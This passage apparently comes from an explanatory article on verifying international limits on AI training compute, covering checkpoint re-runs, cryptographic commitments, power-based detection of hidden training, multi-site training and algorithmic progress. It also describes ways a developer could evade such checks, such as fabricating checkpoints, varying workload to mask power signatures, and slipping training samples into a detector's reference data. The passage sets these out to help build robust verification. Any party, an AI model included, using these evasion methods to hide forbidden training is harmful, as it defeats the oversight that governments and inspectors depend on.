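Shavit presents the system as unfinished and lists the technical problems left to solve. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Those chips limit how small a secret training run the system could detect.

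Baker and colleagues would re-run the samples on a separate cluster that both sides help to secure. The amount of computation this takes depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. If the record of a $5\times10^{26}$-operation run has 1,000 equal segments and the developer fabricated 5% of them, inspectors who re-run just under 60 random segments have a 95% chance of including at least one fabricated segment. But those segments contain about $3\times10^{25}$ operations, which would take a cluster of 1,000 H100s more than two years at 40% utilisation.

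If the record had 100,000 segments instead, 60 of them would take the cluster about nine days. The developer would then have to store 100,000 checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, that is at least 100 petabytes.

A developer might also try to fake the segments. It could join records from different runs, or write "training" code that copies finished weights out of a data file. Baker and colleagues recommend random starting weights and a random data order that the developer can't choose, plus a test of whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it has just seen. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own data during training, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

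Even an honest re-run may not match exactly, because results can depend on the type of chip and on random variation in the hardware. In some experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Inspectors would still have to decide beforehand how large a mismatch to accept.

### Repeated and wasted computation

A real job can also be a cover for secret work if the developer exaggerates how much computation it took. Baker and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

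| False claim | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the same job several times | Look for duplicates and require them to be rare |
| The program contained many calculations that have no effect on the result | Inspect the code, and compare the model's performance with what that much compute normally achieves |
| A large model produced answers that a much smaller one could have predicted | Require the developer to reproduce the model's intermediate results |

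They consider the useless calculations the hardest to rule out. A program can be wasteful by design or because nobody had time to improve it, and the code may look similar in both cases.

Honest developers also repeat work. Meta's Llama 3 training had hundreds of interruptions, and after a crash a developer normally restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats whatever came after it. Inspectors therefore can't reject every duplicate, but they could ask for a record of each crash and accept only the repeated work from the hours between the last checkpoint and the failure.

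### Fixing the records in advance

Re-running is a much better test if the developer has to finalize its records before it knows which parts the inspectors will choose. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would use cryptographic commitments for this. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but if anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches it.

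Inspectors would collect these strings during the work. Later they would pick some and ask the developer to bring the matching files to a neutral data centre, which both sides inspect and control. Programs there would check the files and release only the result, so the developer would not have to show its model to a rival.

A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file could have been false from the start. The strings therefore have to come from equipment that records what the chips did. Harack and colleagues suggest using either the security features of existing AI chips or new network devices that process all the traffic between machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, develops the second option with simple devices that nobody can reprogram. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally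 below 1%.

The draft also argues that a model's total training compute is too coarse to be worth verifying alone, because it doesn't show which models a company runs or what it uses them for. This objection is good for an agreement that restricts uses of AI, but weaker for a compute ceiling, where the parties agreed to limit that total.

Some of the technology exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from several organisations. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Harack thinks this is probably secure enough for commercial models but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

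The neutral data centre and the network devices are still proposals. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. A secure counter inside each chip would probably take longer. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, followed by another four years before enough chips have it.

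### Recognising training from its electricity use

About once a second, the chips in a large training run switch from calculating to exchanging results, and their power use falls and rises again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole data centre could pick up this pattern when the site had declared only inference (running finished models). In simulated readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

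Of eight ways tested to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. Varying the work this much also made learning less efficient, so small training experiments needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If this penalty also applied to large models, the 50,000 missing H100s would need 11 to 21 days, instead of 6, to match a model that normally takes $10^{25}$ operations.

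These results come from simulations, and no one has yet tried the method on a real data centre with many chips. Tests on single chips have used real measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring the current a chip drew.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector on one H200. The detector learned only what the permitted work looked like and flagged everything else, so it did not need examples of every way to hide other work. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

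One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely. But if each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, which is reasonable because a large training run uses many chips.

The recordings of permitted work are a more serious weakness. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, and the program then missed every sample from one kind of hidden training. The added samples caused no extra alarms, so nothing would have warned the inspectors. Testing the program on ordinary training would not have revealed the problem either, because the program still recognised more than 99% of it. Inspectors would need to be certain what the chip was running during every second of the recordings.

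Power measurements are most useful for the customer term of the balance, because they can show that chips declared as serving customers were training instead. They help much less at a site that has declared a training run. The power draw there should show the rhythm of training anyway, and that rhythm doesn't reveal whether the run took $5\times10^{25}$ operations or $5\times10^{26}$.

### Training spread over several sites

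A developer can split a training run between sites, so small discrepancies at each site may add up to enough compute to train a large model. If 20 sites each have 2,500 H100s' worth of unexplained time, the total is equivalent to the 50,000 chips in the first example. Auditors should therefore add up the unexplained chip-hours at all the sites a company or government controls, including any it rents abroad.

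Baker and colleagues also suggest a safety margin, such as investigating when either declared or undeclared sites could account for half of a forbidden run. Otherwise, a developer could stay just under the limit at each type of site and exceed it overall.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes making the sites harder to combine. Chips in groups of, say, 128 would have fast connections to each other but very slow connections outside the group. The chips could still serve customers, because sending text needs little bandwidth. In ordinary training, however, each group would have to exchange updates for the whole model at every step, which would take about 13 minutes for a one-terabyte model even at 10 gigabits per second.

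The limit would be less effective if developers learned to train with much smaller or less frequent updates. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will do this with little loss of efficiency, and therefore want inspectors to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

### Better algorithms

Improvements in training methods don't change how many operations a chip can perform, but they do change what a developer can achieve with them. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it is

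$$C(t) = C(0)\,2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose the compute needed to train a given model halves every year. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $1.25\times10^{25}$ in three years. The invented country's ledger could reliably detect a loss of 30,700 chips. If these were H100s, they would need 95 days to train the model today, but only 12 days in three years. The auditor would have to keep improving the ledger to rule out the training of the same model.

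Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but the largest developers are also using more compute, which is a reason to raise it. Ansari reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models no longer near the frontier. Some researchers have recommended raising the European threshold to $10^{26}$. Harack and colleagues want agreements to allow quick revisions in either direction.

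Baker and colleagues doubt that any compute limit could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They think verification should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production and perhaps the expensive experiments that lead to better algorithms. Such experiments can be much smaller than the training runs of leading models, so auditors would have to account for a site's chip-hours much more precisely to find them.
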